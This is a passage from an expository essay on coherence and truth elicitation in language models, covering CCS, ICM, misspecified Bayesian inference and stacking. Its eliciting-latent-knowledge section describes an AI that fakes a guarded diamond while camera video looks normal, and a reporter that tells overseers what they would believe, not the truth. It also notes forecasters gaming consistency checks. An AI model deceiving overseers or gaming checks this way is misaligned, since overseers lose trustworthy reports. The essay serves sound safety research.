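A contradiction reveals that something is wrong but not which score to change. If the errors in the scorer's probabilities for A and not-A are e₁ and e₂, the pair of 0.7 and 0.5 tells us only that

e₁ + e₂ = 0.2

The whole error might be in the first score or in the second, or the first might be 0.3 too high and the second 0.1 too low. Related questions add equations, but each question also adds a score with an unknown error.

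Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, illustrate the difficulty with an election. A forecaster gives a candidate a probability of 0.40 of winning by at least 1% of the vote and 0.50 of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts contradict each other, because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.45 for both. If the correct probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the correction makes the first forecast wrong when it was already right.

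Building a posterior resolves such conflicts by discarding the direct answer and keeping the prior and likelihoods. For the cancelled ferry, it keeps 0.865 and rejects 0.4. In Potash's results, the posterior computed this way was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

The gap was still a useful warning, because within every model larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this follows from arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. But the models differed in which answer was more often the better one. When the two answers were far apart, the one built from the parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini, 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 38% for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

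Finding the faulty score therefore requires evidence about how accurate each score is, such as the scorer's record on earlier questions with known answers. Suppose that, on this record, its probabilities for statements like A typically err by 0.05 and those for statements like not-A by 0.15, with independent errors that average zero. Under these assumptions, the best correction divides the excess of 0.2 in proportion to the squared errors, a ratio of 1 to 9. The pair becomes 0.68 and 0.32, instead of the 0.6 and 0.4 that an equal split would give.

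Another source is the data behind a particular score. Potash gave models a table of battery tests and asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if a technician imposed slow charging on it. DeepSeek's direct answer was 0.6735, but its component estimates implied 0.605. The table shows that the direct answer was wrong, because it matched, to every digit, the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, most of which came from the better production line.

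The reasoning behind each forecast can also help correct contradictions. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-5.1 with web search to forecast the original questions and related ones. They then trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts in each group after reading all of them and their reasoning. The training gave about equal weight to penalties for inaccuracy on questions with known outcomes, contradictions within each group, and large departures from the original forecasts. The table compares the results on later questions, where negative changes are improvements.

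| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations where probabilities must sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model with reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model reconciling the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained language model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that some coherent set of probabilities is better than the contradictory one. The Brier scores here also cover only the original questions, so even the nearest coherent probabilities were not guaranteed to improve them.

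The trained model was the most accurate, although some contradictions remained. Without the reasoning, its gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as choosing the nearest coherent probabilities, so the reasoning seems to have helped it work out which forecasts to change. But much of the 9.3% may come from having more forecasts to draw on, since averaging ten of them gave 6.6%. The method also used information from outside the scorer, through web searches for each related question and the real outcomes used in training.

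### When training bends correct scores

Training that penalises only contradictions does not distinguish correct scores from wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues use the penalty (p + q − 1)², where p and q are the probabilities of a claim and its negation. Its slope with respect to either probability is 2(p + q − 1), so if p is 0.7 and q is 0.5, the penalty pushes both down equally hard, even if 0.7 is correct. In a real network, many scores depend on the same parameters, and how far each score moves also depends on how easily training can change it.

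The damage can be much worse when wrong scores outnumber good ones. Suppose a network gives the brain folklore a probability of 0.9 in each of ten popular wordings but 0.1 in one technical wording. All eleven statements mean the same thing, so they should have the same probability. The nearest coherent set gives each the average, 0.83. The ten wrong scores improve slightly, while the one good score rises from 0.1 to 0.83. The summed squared error still falls, from 8.11 to 7.53, as the theorem guarantees.

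Before the correction, the score for the technical wording disagreed with the others, which could have prompted someone to check the claim. Afterwards, all the scores agree on the falsehood. Training on contradictions can therefore remove both the correct score and the disagreement that signaled an error.

A network could also satisfy many checks without becoming more accurate. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster can pass the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks by answering 50% to every question. They expect a wide variety of checks to be harder to pass without a consistent picture of the world, but warn that a model trained on consistency might still learn to exploit the measure. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed betting profit as a training signal, though they note that a forecaster that is certain of a single false outcome is perfectly coherent.

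Training for accuracy can also affect coherence unevenly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the checks of Paleka and colleagues to an 8-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning for forecasting. Violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the check for two events happening together, but the model became less consistent on negations.

Yuan and colleagues penalise departures from the original forecasts, which limits how far training can move correct scores but equally limits how far it can move wrong ones. Only their penalty for inaccuracy, which depends on real outcomes, favours correct scores over wrong ones. A developer who trains a scorer for coherence could hold out some groups of related questions with known answers and compare each wording's Brier score before and after training. If contradictions become rarer but previously accurate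 wordings become less accurate, the training is changing correct scores to fit wrong ones.

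## Searching for truth by consistency alone

Coherence checks can expose contradictions in the probabilities a network states, and they might also help find the network's internal representation of what is true. If that representation follows the rules of logic and few other patterns inside the network do, a search for patterns that follow those rules could find it without labelled answers. Gekhman and colleagues needed labels to read more from a network's hidden states than its answers revealed. A search based on consistency alone could in principle work even on questions that nobody can answer.

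### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method that later work usually starts from, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). For each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they wrote two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". They ran both through a network and recorded the hidden states. The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the first difference, they averaged the hidden states of all the texts ending in "Yes" and subtracted that average from each of them, then did the same for the texts ending in "No".

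A probe, which here is a weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, then turns each hidden state into a probability that the text is true. With p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, training minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero. Without the second term, a probe could score perfectly by assigning 0.5 to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.16 even if the evidence supports exactly those figures, so the method is better suited to sorting statements into two groups than to producing calibrated probabilities.

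The loss also does not determine which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored each probe with each group taken as true and kept the better result, which requires one bit of outside information for each test set. A probe can therefore have true and false swapped, like the reporter that inverts everything.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS with six models on ten datasets, with topics ranging from film reviews to common sense. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, excluding one model that had trained on most of the datasets. The models' direct answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made half of them positive. A classifier trained on labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the adjusted direct answers and the classifier. CCS was also less sensitive than the direct answers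 to the wording of the prompt.

Burns and colleagues also ran a test that bears more directly on honesty. They put wrongly answered questions before each prompt, expecting a model that imitates its context to keep answering wrongly. The bad examples did not affect most of the models. For UnifiedQA, however, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's hidden states still supported correct answers that the model had stopped giving, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only one of the six models.

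### Why any feature can satisfy the loss

The case for CCS rests on the claim that few features other than truth are consistent across negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-no feature of a question can be. Let h be 1 if the question has some property, such as an even number of letters, and 0 if it doesn't. Now take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is

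[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

which is the lowest possible. A probe that tracks the number of letters therefore does as well as a perfect probe for truth.

A second theorem covers probes with imperfect scores. If you replace both of a trained probe's probabilities with one minus their value on any chosen questions, its answers to those questions reverse but its loss stays the same. This holds if the confidence term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, as it does in the corrected version that Farquhar and colleagues used. So for any set of answers, some probe gives those answers at the same loss as the original probe.

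The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training finds them. A probe that takes a weighted sum of hidden states may be unable to count letters. The feature a probe learns depends on the prompt, the details of training and which features are prominent in the hidden states, and none of these is guaranteed to favour truth.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore planted features to see what the probes would learn. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with a random choice of "Banana" or "Shed". The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of them instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

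In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. In a third experiment, the prompt never gave her opinion of the text being classified. It only showed her sorting earlier texts by topic. She sorted them correctly unless they were about a company, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the same wrong answers as Alice about companies but were accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

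It isn't certain that any probe found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the second experiment may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her view emphatically. Either way, the probes didn't detect the tone of the review, and their low loss didn't show that they had missed it.

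The consistency requirement may have contributed little to the results of CCS. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences between paired hidden states vary most, without using the rule about negation, yet its predictions largely matched those of CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair the method by grouping the pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, which can remove a prominent distractor. The paper acknowledges that the most prominent feature left after normalisation need not be knowledge.

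### Internal Coherence Maximization

A richer form of coherence might rule out more of the alternatives. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a whole set of true-or-false labels that make sense together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses a pretrained model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. For a dataset D of statements xᵢ with labels yᵢ, it seeks a high value of

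U(D) = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements) − number of contradictions

The sum measures mutual predictability. The model predicts each statement's label using the other labelled statements as examples, and the score is higher when it gives the assigned label a high probability. Labels score well if they follow a single concept that the model has already learned. The second term counts pairs of labels that break a simple rule, such as the rule that two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be right. It guards against the trivial solution of labelling everything "true", which would make every label easy to predict. The number α, usually between 20 and 50, sets the balance between the two terms.

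Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims. Two say that lying is more harmless than honesty and the reverse, and two say that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code and the reverse. The rule against contradictions leaves four possible labellings. Mutual predictability favours one that gives the claims for honesty and correct code the same label, and the model's understanding of "harmless" makes "true" the more probable label for both. ICM can thus tell which group is true, which CCS could not, but it relies on the model's understanding of a word to do so.

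A thousand statements have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few statements, typically eight.
2. Pick a statement, labelled or not, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in the light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T).

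The temperature T starts at 10 and falls slowly. The search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 61% of the time at first, but only about 2% of the time after a thousand steps. Early on, it can therefore move away from a poor set of labels, and it can relabel any statement later.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the resulting labels. The table compares the percentage accuracy of these models, models trained on supplied labels, and CCS. The supplied labels were correct answers for the first two tasks and single human judgements for the third.

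| Task | ICM labels | Supplied labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |

Another task was to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. By searching for coherence, ICM reached about 80%, the same as with correct labels, and so avoided the limit that human supervision would have placed on the model.

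In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted the correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, and found that ICM's labels still produced better results. They suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes are shared errors of the kind that survive a majority vote, rather than random noise.

They also applied a scaled-up version of ICM to Claude 4 Sonnet, then a leading Anthropic model. They labeled 5,000 pairs of replies this way, trained a reward model on the labels, and trained an assistant against it. Another Anthropic reward model gave this assistant about the same average score as an assistant trained from human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. The ICM reward model was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels.

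ICM did no better than guessing when the target concept was not prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked which of two poems was "better", but the model had no reason to connect quality with the sun. The same difficulty arises with truth whenever a popular belief is easier for the model to recognise than the correct one.

### Tests of these methods in 2026

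Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested which parts of ICM matter. Examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between answering without examples and answering with many correctly labelled ones, so much of the benefit seems to come from showing the model what kind of task it faces. A simple method that fed the model's predictions back as examples and enforced consistency closed 83% to 100% of the gap, without directly maximising mutual predictability.

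Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. With the original code and settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without the correct labels couldn't have known when to stop. Larger datasets also changed the comparison. With around 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods gained less, did not improve or collapsed. They did not test ICM at that size.

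Their most damaging observation concerns TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Wen and colleagues used a consistency rule there that requires two answers to the same question to share a label if they share one in the answer key. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and four of the wrong answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule forces these four to be all true or all false, and since they contradict one another, all false is the natural choice. The rule thus passes on information from the answer key, so the 90.9% may overstate what ICM can do by coherence alone.

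Much the same team then built harder datasets for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). They tested CCS, PCA and the method of feeding back predictions, which had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's, but they did not test ICM itself. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation, and less than 2 with a change of tense.

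The failure was plainer on a dataset of political claims. Each claim had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning. When the prompt was about which claims were correct, nearly every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. The exceptions combined the outputs of many PCA probes, but they were unreliable on other tests.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed correct answer. The methods were about as confident about the value judgements as about the maths. This may be partly because the two kinds of text look so different, which Canavan and colleagues accept is unrealistic. They worry most about failures that go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no answer key to check them against.

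### Two reporters that never contradict themselves

Like truths, a person's political views or Alice's opinions can form a consistent system. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that adding more consistency rules won't solve the problem. Representing what different groups and cultures believe helps a network predict text, and those representations could also satisfy the new rules.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had already described a sharper version of the problem, in which an AI system guards a diamond. The system predicts what a security camera would show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake, and the video looks just as good. To predict that video correctly, the system must somehow represent the swap. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a "reporter",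 an additional part of the network that answers questions using the system's internal states, to mention the swap. LawZero's Scientist AI proposal includes an answer to this problem.

Training on questions that people can answer could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator converts what the system represents into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video and the plan would believe, and reports that. The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so they have the same training loss when all the labels are correct. If the labelers make any mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

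Suppose a plan has swapped the diamond and the video shows a diamond on its pedestal. The table gives invented probabilities for each reporter.

| Statement | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in the vault | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| The diamond is not in the vault | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| The video shows the vault as it is | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| The video shows the vault as it is, and the diamond is there | 0.02 | 0.96 |
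| The diamond is in the vault, given that the video shows the vault as it is | 1 | 1 |

Each column is coherent, because the first two rows sum to 1 and the third row times the fifth equals the fourth. The correction that is guaranteed to reduce the error of contradictory probabilities would therefore leave both columns unchanged. CCS would not distinguish the columns on the first two rows either, since its loss is 0.03², or 0.0009, for both.

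Christiano and colleagues model human judgement as Bayesian inference. Their human simulator could therefore compute the exact posterior from a person's prior and likelihoods and still be wrong about the diamond.

### What breaks the tie

A verified fact can separate the two reporters if it concerns a case where they disagree. Suppose a jeweller examines the stone and finds that it is fake. The direct translator gave that finding a probability of 0.97 and the human simulator gave it 0.03, a ratio of about 32 to 1. Checking a vault that nobody has tampered with gives a ratio of 1, because both reporters expect a diamond, so even a thousand such checks would not separate them.

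Cases where people are fooled but someone knows the truth are hard to find. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person secretly tamper with the vault and then label the footage. This catches a reporter that imitates a casual viewer, but not one that imitates a thorough viewer who checks for every trick a person could devise. AI assistants could teach people more tricks, but the system might still learn some that no feasible amount of research would uncover. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data are not enough in the worst case. They deliberately use a strict standard, under which a single plausible failure rules out a method, so verified labels may still work well in practice.

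The evidence is mixed. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled comparisons of numbers, such as whether one is larger than another, and used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. On a 70-billion-parameter model, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time. No unsupervised method exceeded 75% when at least 99% of its training examples were safe. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the same kind of probe scored only 67%.

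Simplicity is another possible tie-breaker. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) interprets methods such as ICM in this way. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, under which the most coherent set of answers is also the one with the shortest description. This gives a principled reason to prefer coherent answers when labels are scarce, but the prior comes from human-written text, which includes folklore.

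Suppose 100 statements have two candidate sets of labels, one true and one based on folklore. Given the other labels in the same set, a model predicts each folklore label with probability 0.8 and each true label with probability 0.7. The folklore set then leads by 100 × log(0.8/0.7), or 13.4 nats, which is odds of more than 600,000 to 1. Adding similar unlabelled statements increases the lead. If someone checks a few statements on which the sets disagree, using a method that is wrong 1% of the time, each check that supports the true set adds log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6 nats, in its favour. Three such checks outweigh the folklore set's lead from all 100 unlabelled statements.

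A preference for short or fast programs could equally select the wrong reporter. Translating a system's internal states into human terms may take more computation than predicting what a viewer would think, in which case the preference would select the human simulator.

An intervention changes one thing, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the answer changes too. The experiments with Alice did this by changing her opinion while leaving the review alone. Replacing "Alice thinks it is positive" with "Alice loved it" could test whether the probes merely matched words. For the vault, one could compare two plans that lead to the same video, where only one plan swaps the diamond, and does so in a way no viewer could recognise. The direct translator's answer should differ between the plans, unlike the human simulator's.

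Rewarding a reporter because its answers change is not enough. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to favour reporters whose answers are sensitive to the system's internal state, and a counterexample in which a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to draw one of the situations a viewer would consider possible. Its answers would vary from plan to plan, but each would be a draw from the human simulator's coherent posterior. To catch this, someone has to know independently which plan swapped the diamond and check that the answer changes for that plan.

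## Bayesian inference with a wrong likelihood

Each check that supports the truth over folklore adds a few nats to the log-odds, so a few good checks can settle a question. Errors in a scorer's likelihoods also add up, and with enough data they can make the posterior more confident and less accurate than the scorer's prior.

### A small error repeated every day

Suppose a bus is late on half of all days because of roadworks. The rival explanation is a shortage of drivers, which would make it late on 37.9% of days. A scorer assigns the two explanations equal priors. Its probability of a late bus is correct for a driver shortage but too low for roadworks, at 34.6%.

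With correct likelihoods, the average day moves the log-odds towards roadworks by

0.5 × log(0.5/0.379) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.621) = 0.03 nats

With the scorer's likelihoods, it moves them away from roadworks:

0.5 × log(0.346/0.379) + 0.5 × log(0.654/0.621) = −0.02 nats

Each day, the scorer is therefore off by 0.05 nats, which means it understates the odds on roadworks by about 5%. The table gives the posterior for roadworks if the bus is late on exactly half the days.

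| Days | Correct likelihoods | Scorer's likelihoods | Scorer's likelihoods to the power 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 500 | almost 1 | 0.00005 | 0.27 |
| 5,000 | almost 1 | almost 0 | 0.00005 |

The last column shows the effect of tempering, a common precaution that raises every likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. A power of 0.1 shrinks each day's effect on the log-odds to a tenth. The posterior still converges on the same wrong conclusion, but it takes ten times as long.

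Before the first day, the scorer's probability of 0.5 for roadworks has a squared error of 0.25. After 500 days, the squared error is almost 1, the worst possible.

A more cautious calculation would allow for mistakes in the likelihoods. Suppose the scorer's past record shows that its estimates of such rates are typically off by 15 percentage points, with normally distributed errors. For a bus that is late half the time, the scorer's rate is 15.4 points too low if roadworks are the cause and 12.1 points too low if a driver shortage is. Neither error is unusual, so the posterior for roadworks is about 0.45. It stays close to that however many days pass, because further days measure the bus's lateness more precisely but provide no information about the scorer's error. This calculation depends on the past record, which has to come from outside the scorer.

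Imran and colleagues found that language models' direct answers moved less than half as far as the models' own likelihoods required, much as if the models had tempered those likelihoods. If the likelihoods contain shared errors, this shortfall could make the direct answer more accurate than the computed posterior, though nothing in the experiment suggests that such errors cause the shortfall.

### Berk's result and the nearest hypothesis

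Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a hypothesis is from the truth. If P*(d) is the actual probability of an observation d, the divergence of hypothesis h from the truth is

D(P* ‖ h) = Σ P*(d) × log [P*(d) / P(d | h)]

with the sum taken over all possible observations. It is the average number of nats per observation by which h does worse at predicting the data than the true probabilities would. It is zero if h gives every observation its true probability and positive otherwise. For the bus, the divergence is 0.03 for the driver shortage and 0.05 for roadworks with the scorer's likelihood. The difference, 0.02, is the amount by which the driver shortage pulls ahead each day.

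The same subtraction works for any pair of hypotheses, so the posterior should concentrate on the one with the smallest divergence in the long run. Robert Berk proved a version of this in 1966. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) states that the posterior eventually concentrates on the set of models closest to the truth. A candidate with exactly the right likelihood has zero divergence, so the posterior concentrates on it if it is among the hypotheses. Otherwise, the posterior probability of the nearest wrong candidate still approaches one.

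"Nearest" here describes an explanation together with its likelihood. The sentence "roadworks are delaying the bus" is true, but the posterior assigns it probability using the scorer's likelihood, which underestimates how many delays roadworks cause. A true explanation can therefore receive less probability than a false one whose likelihood happens to fit the data better.

The nearest hypothesis may also work well for one question and badly for another. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, consider fitting a normal distribution to data that are not normal. The posterior converges to the correct mean and standard deviation, so it answers questions about typical values well, but it can underestimate the probability of an event six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of 14 million. They admit that this extreme case would be obvious from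 the data. But catastrophic events lie in the tails, and a distribution with a normal-looking middle and somewhat fatter tails might not be obvious.

If several hypotheses are equally near the truth, the posterior may never settle. Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) gives an example, and Grünwald and van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives a simpler one. A fair coin is tossed repeatedly, but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time. Each extra head multiplies the odds on the second hypothesis by 4, and each extra tail divides them by 4. A fair coin can easily land heads 55 times in 100, and the odds are then 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, in favour of 80%. If it lands heads 45 times instead, the odds are about a million to one in favour of 20%.

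Even when the nearest hypothesis is unique, the posterior may not concentrate around it. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) gives examples where it fails to, although the prior puts weight close to that hypothesis.

### How averaging over models went wrong

Grünwald and van Ommen found a similar failure in linear regression, one of the most widely used statistical methods. They generated artificial data with 50 inputs, of which only the first four affected the output:

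Y = 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise

Each candidate model used the first k inputs, with k ranging from 0 to 50, and Bayes' rule weighted the models. The model with four inputs could represent the equation exactly. Every candidate also assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere, but the researchers generated data that violated this assumption. They tossed a coin for each data point. On tails, they drew the inputs at random and added noise with a variance of 1/20. On heads, they set the inputs and the output to exactly zero, with no noise.

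The zeros harmed Bayesian averaging even though they lie exactly on the line it is supposed to find. It performed very well in a control experiment without them, where the noise had a constant variance of 1/40. With the zeros included, the posterior favoured models with far too many inputs, and until about the hundredth data point its squared prediction error was around three times that of the best candidate. It was also overconfident, since its predictions were less accurate than it implied. It recovered at large sample sizes, but raising the number of inputs from 50 to 100 delayed the recovery. The researchers suspect that with an unlimited number of inputs it would never recover, though their evidence is from simulations, not a proof.

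The problem came from averaging the candidates' predictions. No single candidate can have low noise near zero and high noise elsewhere, but a mixture of complicated candidates can come close. Their predictions agree near zero and differ elsewhere, so the average prediction is narrow near zero and wider further out, much like the real noise. The mixture therefore gave the data a higher probability than the best single candidate did, even though its members were individually poor. Because Bayesian updating favors higher probability for the data, the poor candidates kept their weight.

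In the published version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) call this hypercompression, because better predictions of the data also allow a shorter encoding of it. Hypercompression is itself a warning sign that the model or prior is wrong. If both had been right, the mixture's lead over the best candidate after about 90 data points would have had a probability below e⁻³⁰, about one in ten trillion.

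Their repair, SafeBayes, tempers the likelihood with a power η, which they call the learning rate, and chooses η from the data:

1. For each of a range of values of η from 1 down to 1/256, compute the tempered posterior from the data points seen so far.
2. Measure how badly each candidate predicts the next data point, as −log of the probability it gives to that point, and average these losses using the posterior weights.
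3. Add up the averages over the whole dataset and choose the η with the lowest total.

Ordinary Bayesian methods average the candidates' predictions and then measure the loss of the combined prediction. SafeBayes measures each candidate's loss and then averages the losses, so poor candidates don't score well just because their combined prediction is good. Choosing the learning rate η by the loss of the combined prediction tended to leave it near 1 and didn't solve the problem.

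SafeBayes needed about twice as many points on the corrupted data as on the clean data to reach the same accuracy. That is about as good as one could hope for, because half of the corrupted points were identical and carried little information. In a related experiment that fitted polynomials to 100 points, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4. On clean data, SafeBayes was only slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian averaging.

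Tempering worked here because the nearest candidate had the right equation, and tempering only had to stop the posterior from drifting away from that candidate. In the bus example, the nearest candidate is the false explanation, the driver shortage. SafeBayes would be unlikely to choose a low learning rate, because the driver shortage predicts the next day better than the scorer's version of roadworks. In a supplement to the published paper, Grünwald and van Ommen accept that SafeBayes cannot handle every problem caused by misspecification.

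### Brittleness

Owhadi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, two people could use arbitrarily close models, see the same data and reach opposite conclusions.

One of their examples is estimating the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single reading of 0.5. A reasonable family of distributions gives an estimate of 0.5. A second family is the same, except that every member has its probability density divided by a billion in a very narrow interval around 0.5, unless its mean is close to 1. The altered distributions are almost indistinguishable from the originals, since they differ only in that interval. But the reading falls inside it, so the members with a mean close to 1 become far more plausible than the rest, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1.

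The theorem requires data that vary continuously and a measurement precise enough to place the reading inside the gap. It also treats two models as close when they give events similar probabilities, and a deep but narrow gap barely affects this measure. Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes, or when only finitely many features of the distribution are unknown. A related paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), remarks that the problem does not seem to come mainly from the Bayesian method and applies more generally.

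Critics can object that the altered family is contrived, because someone had to see the reading before deciding where to put the gap. Owhadi and colleagues reply that a worst-case analysis always involves finding the most damaging model given the data. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a network's errors are unlikely to fall in exactly the wrong place by accident. The main theorem also doesn't cover the bus example, which has only two outcomes a day.

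Another of their calculations is more relevant to scorers. They set up a problem in which the highest possible prior estimate of a certain probability is 0.5, and then suppose that the probability of each data point is known only to within a factor γ. After n data points, the highest possible posterior estimate is

1 / (1 + γ⁻²ⁿ)

If each probability could be wrong by 5% (γ = 1.05), this is 0.73 after 10 data points and 0.9999 after 100. The worst case occurs only when every error favours the same conclusion, which is rare if the errors are independent but happens when the same error affects every data point.

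If γ is exactly 1, every hypothesis gives the data the same probability, so the estimate cannot go wrong in this way, but the data cannot improve it either. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict. Tempering has the same trade-off, since raising the likelihood to the power zero leaves the prior unchanged however much data there is.

### Posterior predictive checks

After 500 days, the posterior probability of the driver shortage is 0.99995, even though the driver shortage explains the data badly. The posterior doesn't reflect the poor fit because it only compares the candidate explanations with one another.

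A posterior predictive check draws explanations from the posterior, generates artificial data from each and tests whether the real data look similar. Under the scorer's likelihoods, a driver shortage would make the bus late on about 190 of 500 days, with a standard deviation of 11. The bus was actually late on 250 days, more than five standard deviations above that prediction. Roadworks would make it late on only about 173 days, which fits the data even worse. So neither explanation is adequate with the likelihood the scorer gives it.

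Owhadi and colleagues suggest such checks as one way to avoid brittleness, though they regard this as a step outside the strictly Bayesian framework. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) justifies the checks on the ground that if a model predicts the observed data badly, there is little reason to trust its other conclusions.

Whether a check detects a wrong likelihood depends on what it compares. In the regression experiment, the best candidate had the correct overall variance of 1/40, so it would have passed a check on the overall spread of the errors. It would have failed a count of points with an error of exactly zero, because half of the real points had zero error and continuous noise almost never produces that. Someone has to think of the right comparison, and a language model that has not identified what is wrong with its likelihoods may not suggest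 it.

The check also needs real data that the scorer didn't write or interpret. If the same network uses the bus company's reports to classify days as late, the same mistake could affect both the artificial and real data. And a failed check doesn't show which likelihood to correct, because raising either explanation's rate of late days to 50% would make it pass. Data on how often buses on other routes were late during roadworks could show that the roadworks likelihood is the one to change.

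### Stacking

Instead of asking which candidate is true, stacking looks for the combination that predicts best. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, choose weights w₁ to w_K for K models, none negative and adding up to one, that maximise

(1/n) × Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | all the other data, model k)

Each model predicts each data point from a fit to the other points, so memorising a point does not improve its score. The paper describes ordinary Bayesian averaging as appropriate when the true model is among the candidates, which LawZero's proposal assumes, but flawed otherwise.

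In their simplest example, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4, and the eight candidates are normal distributions with means 1 through 8. With enough data, Bayesian averaging puts all its weight on the nearest candidate, the one with mean 3. Stacking keeps a combination of candidates and predicts better except in very small samples.

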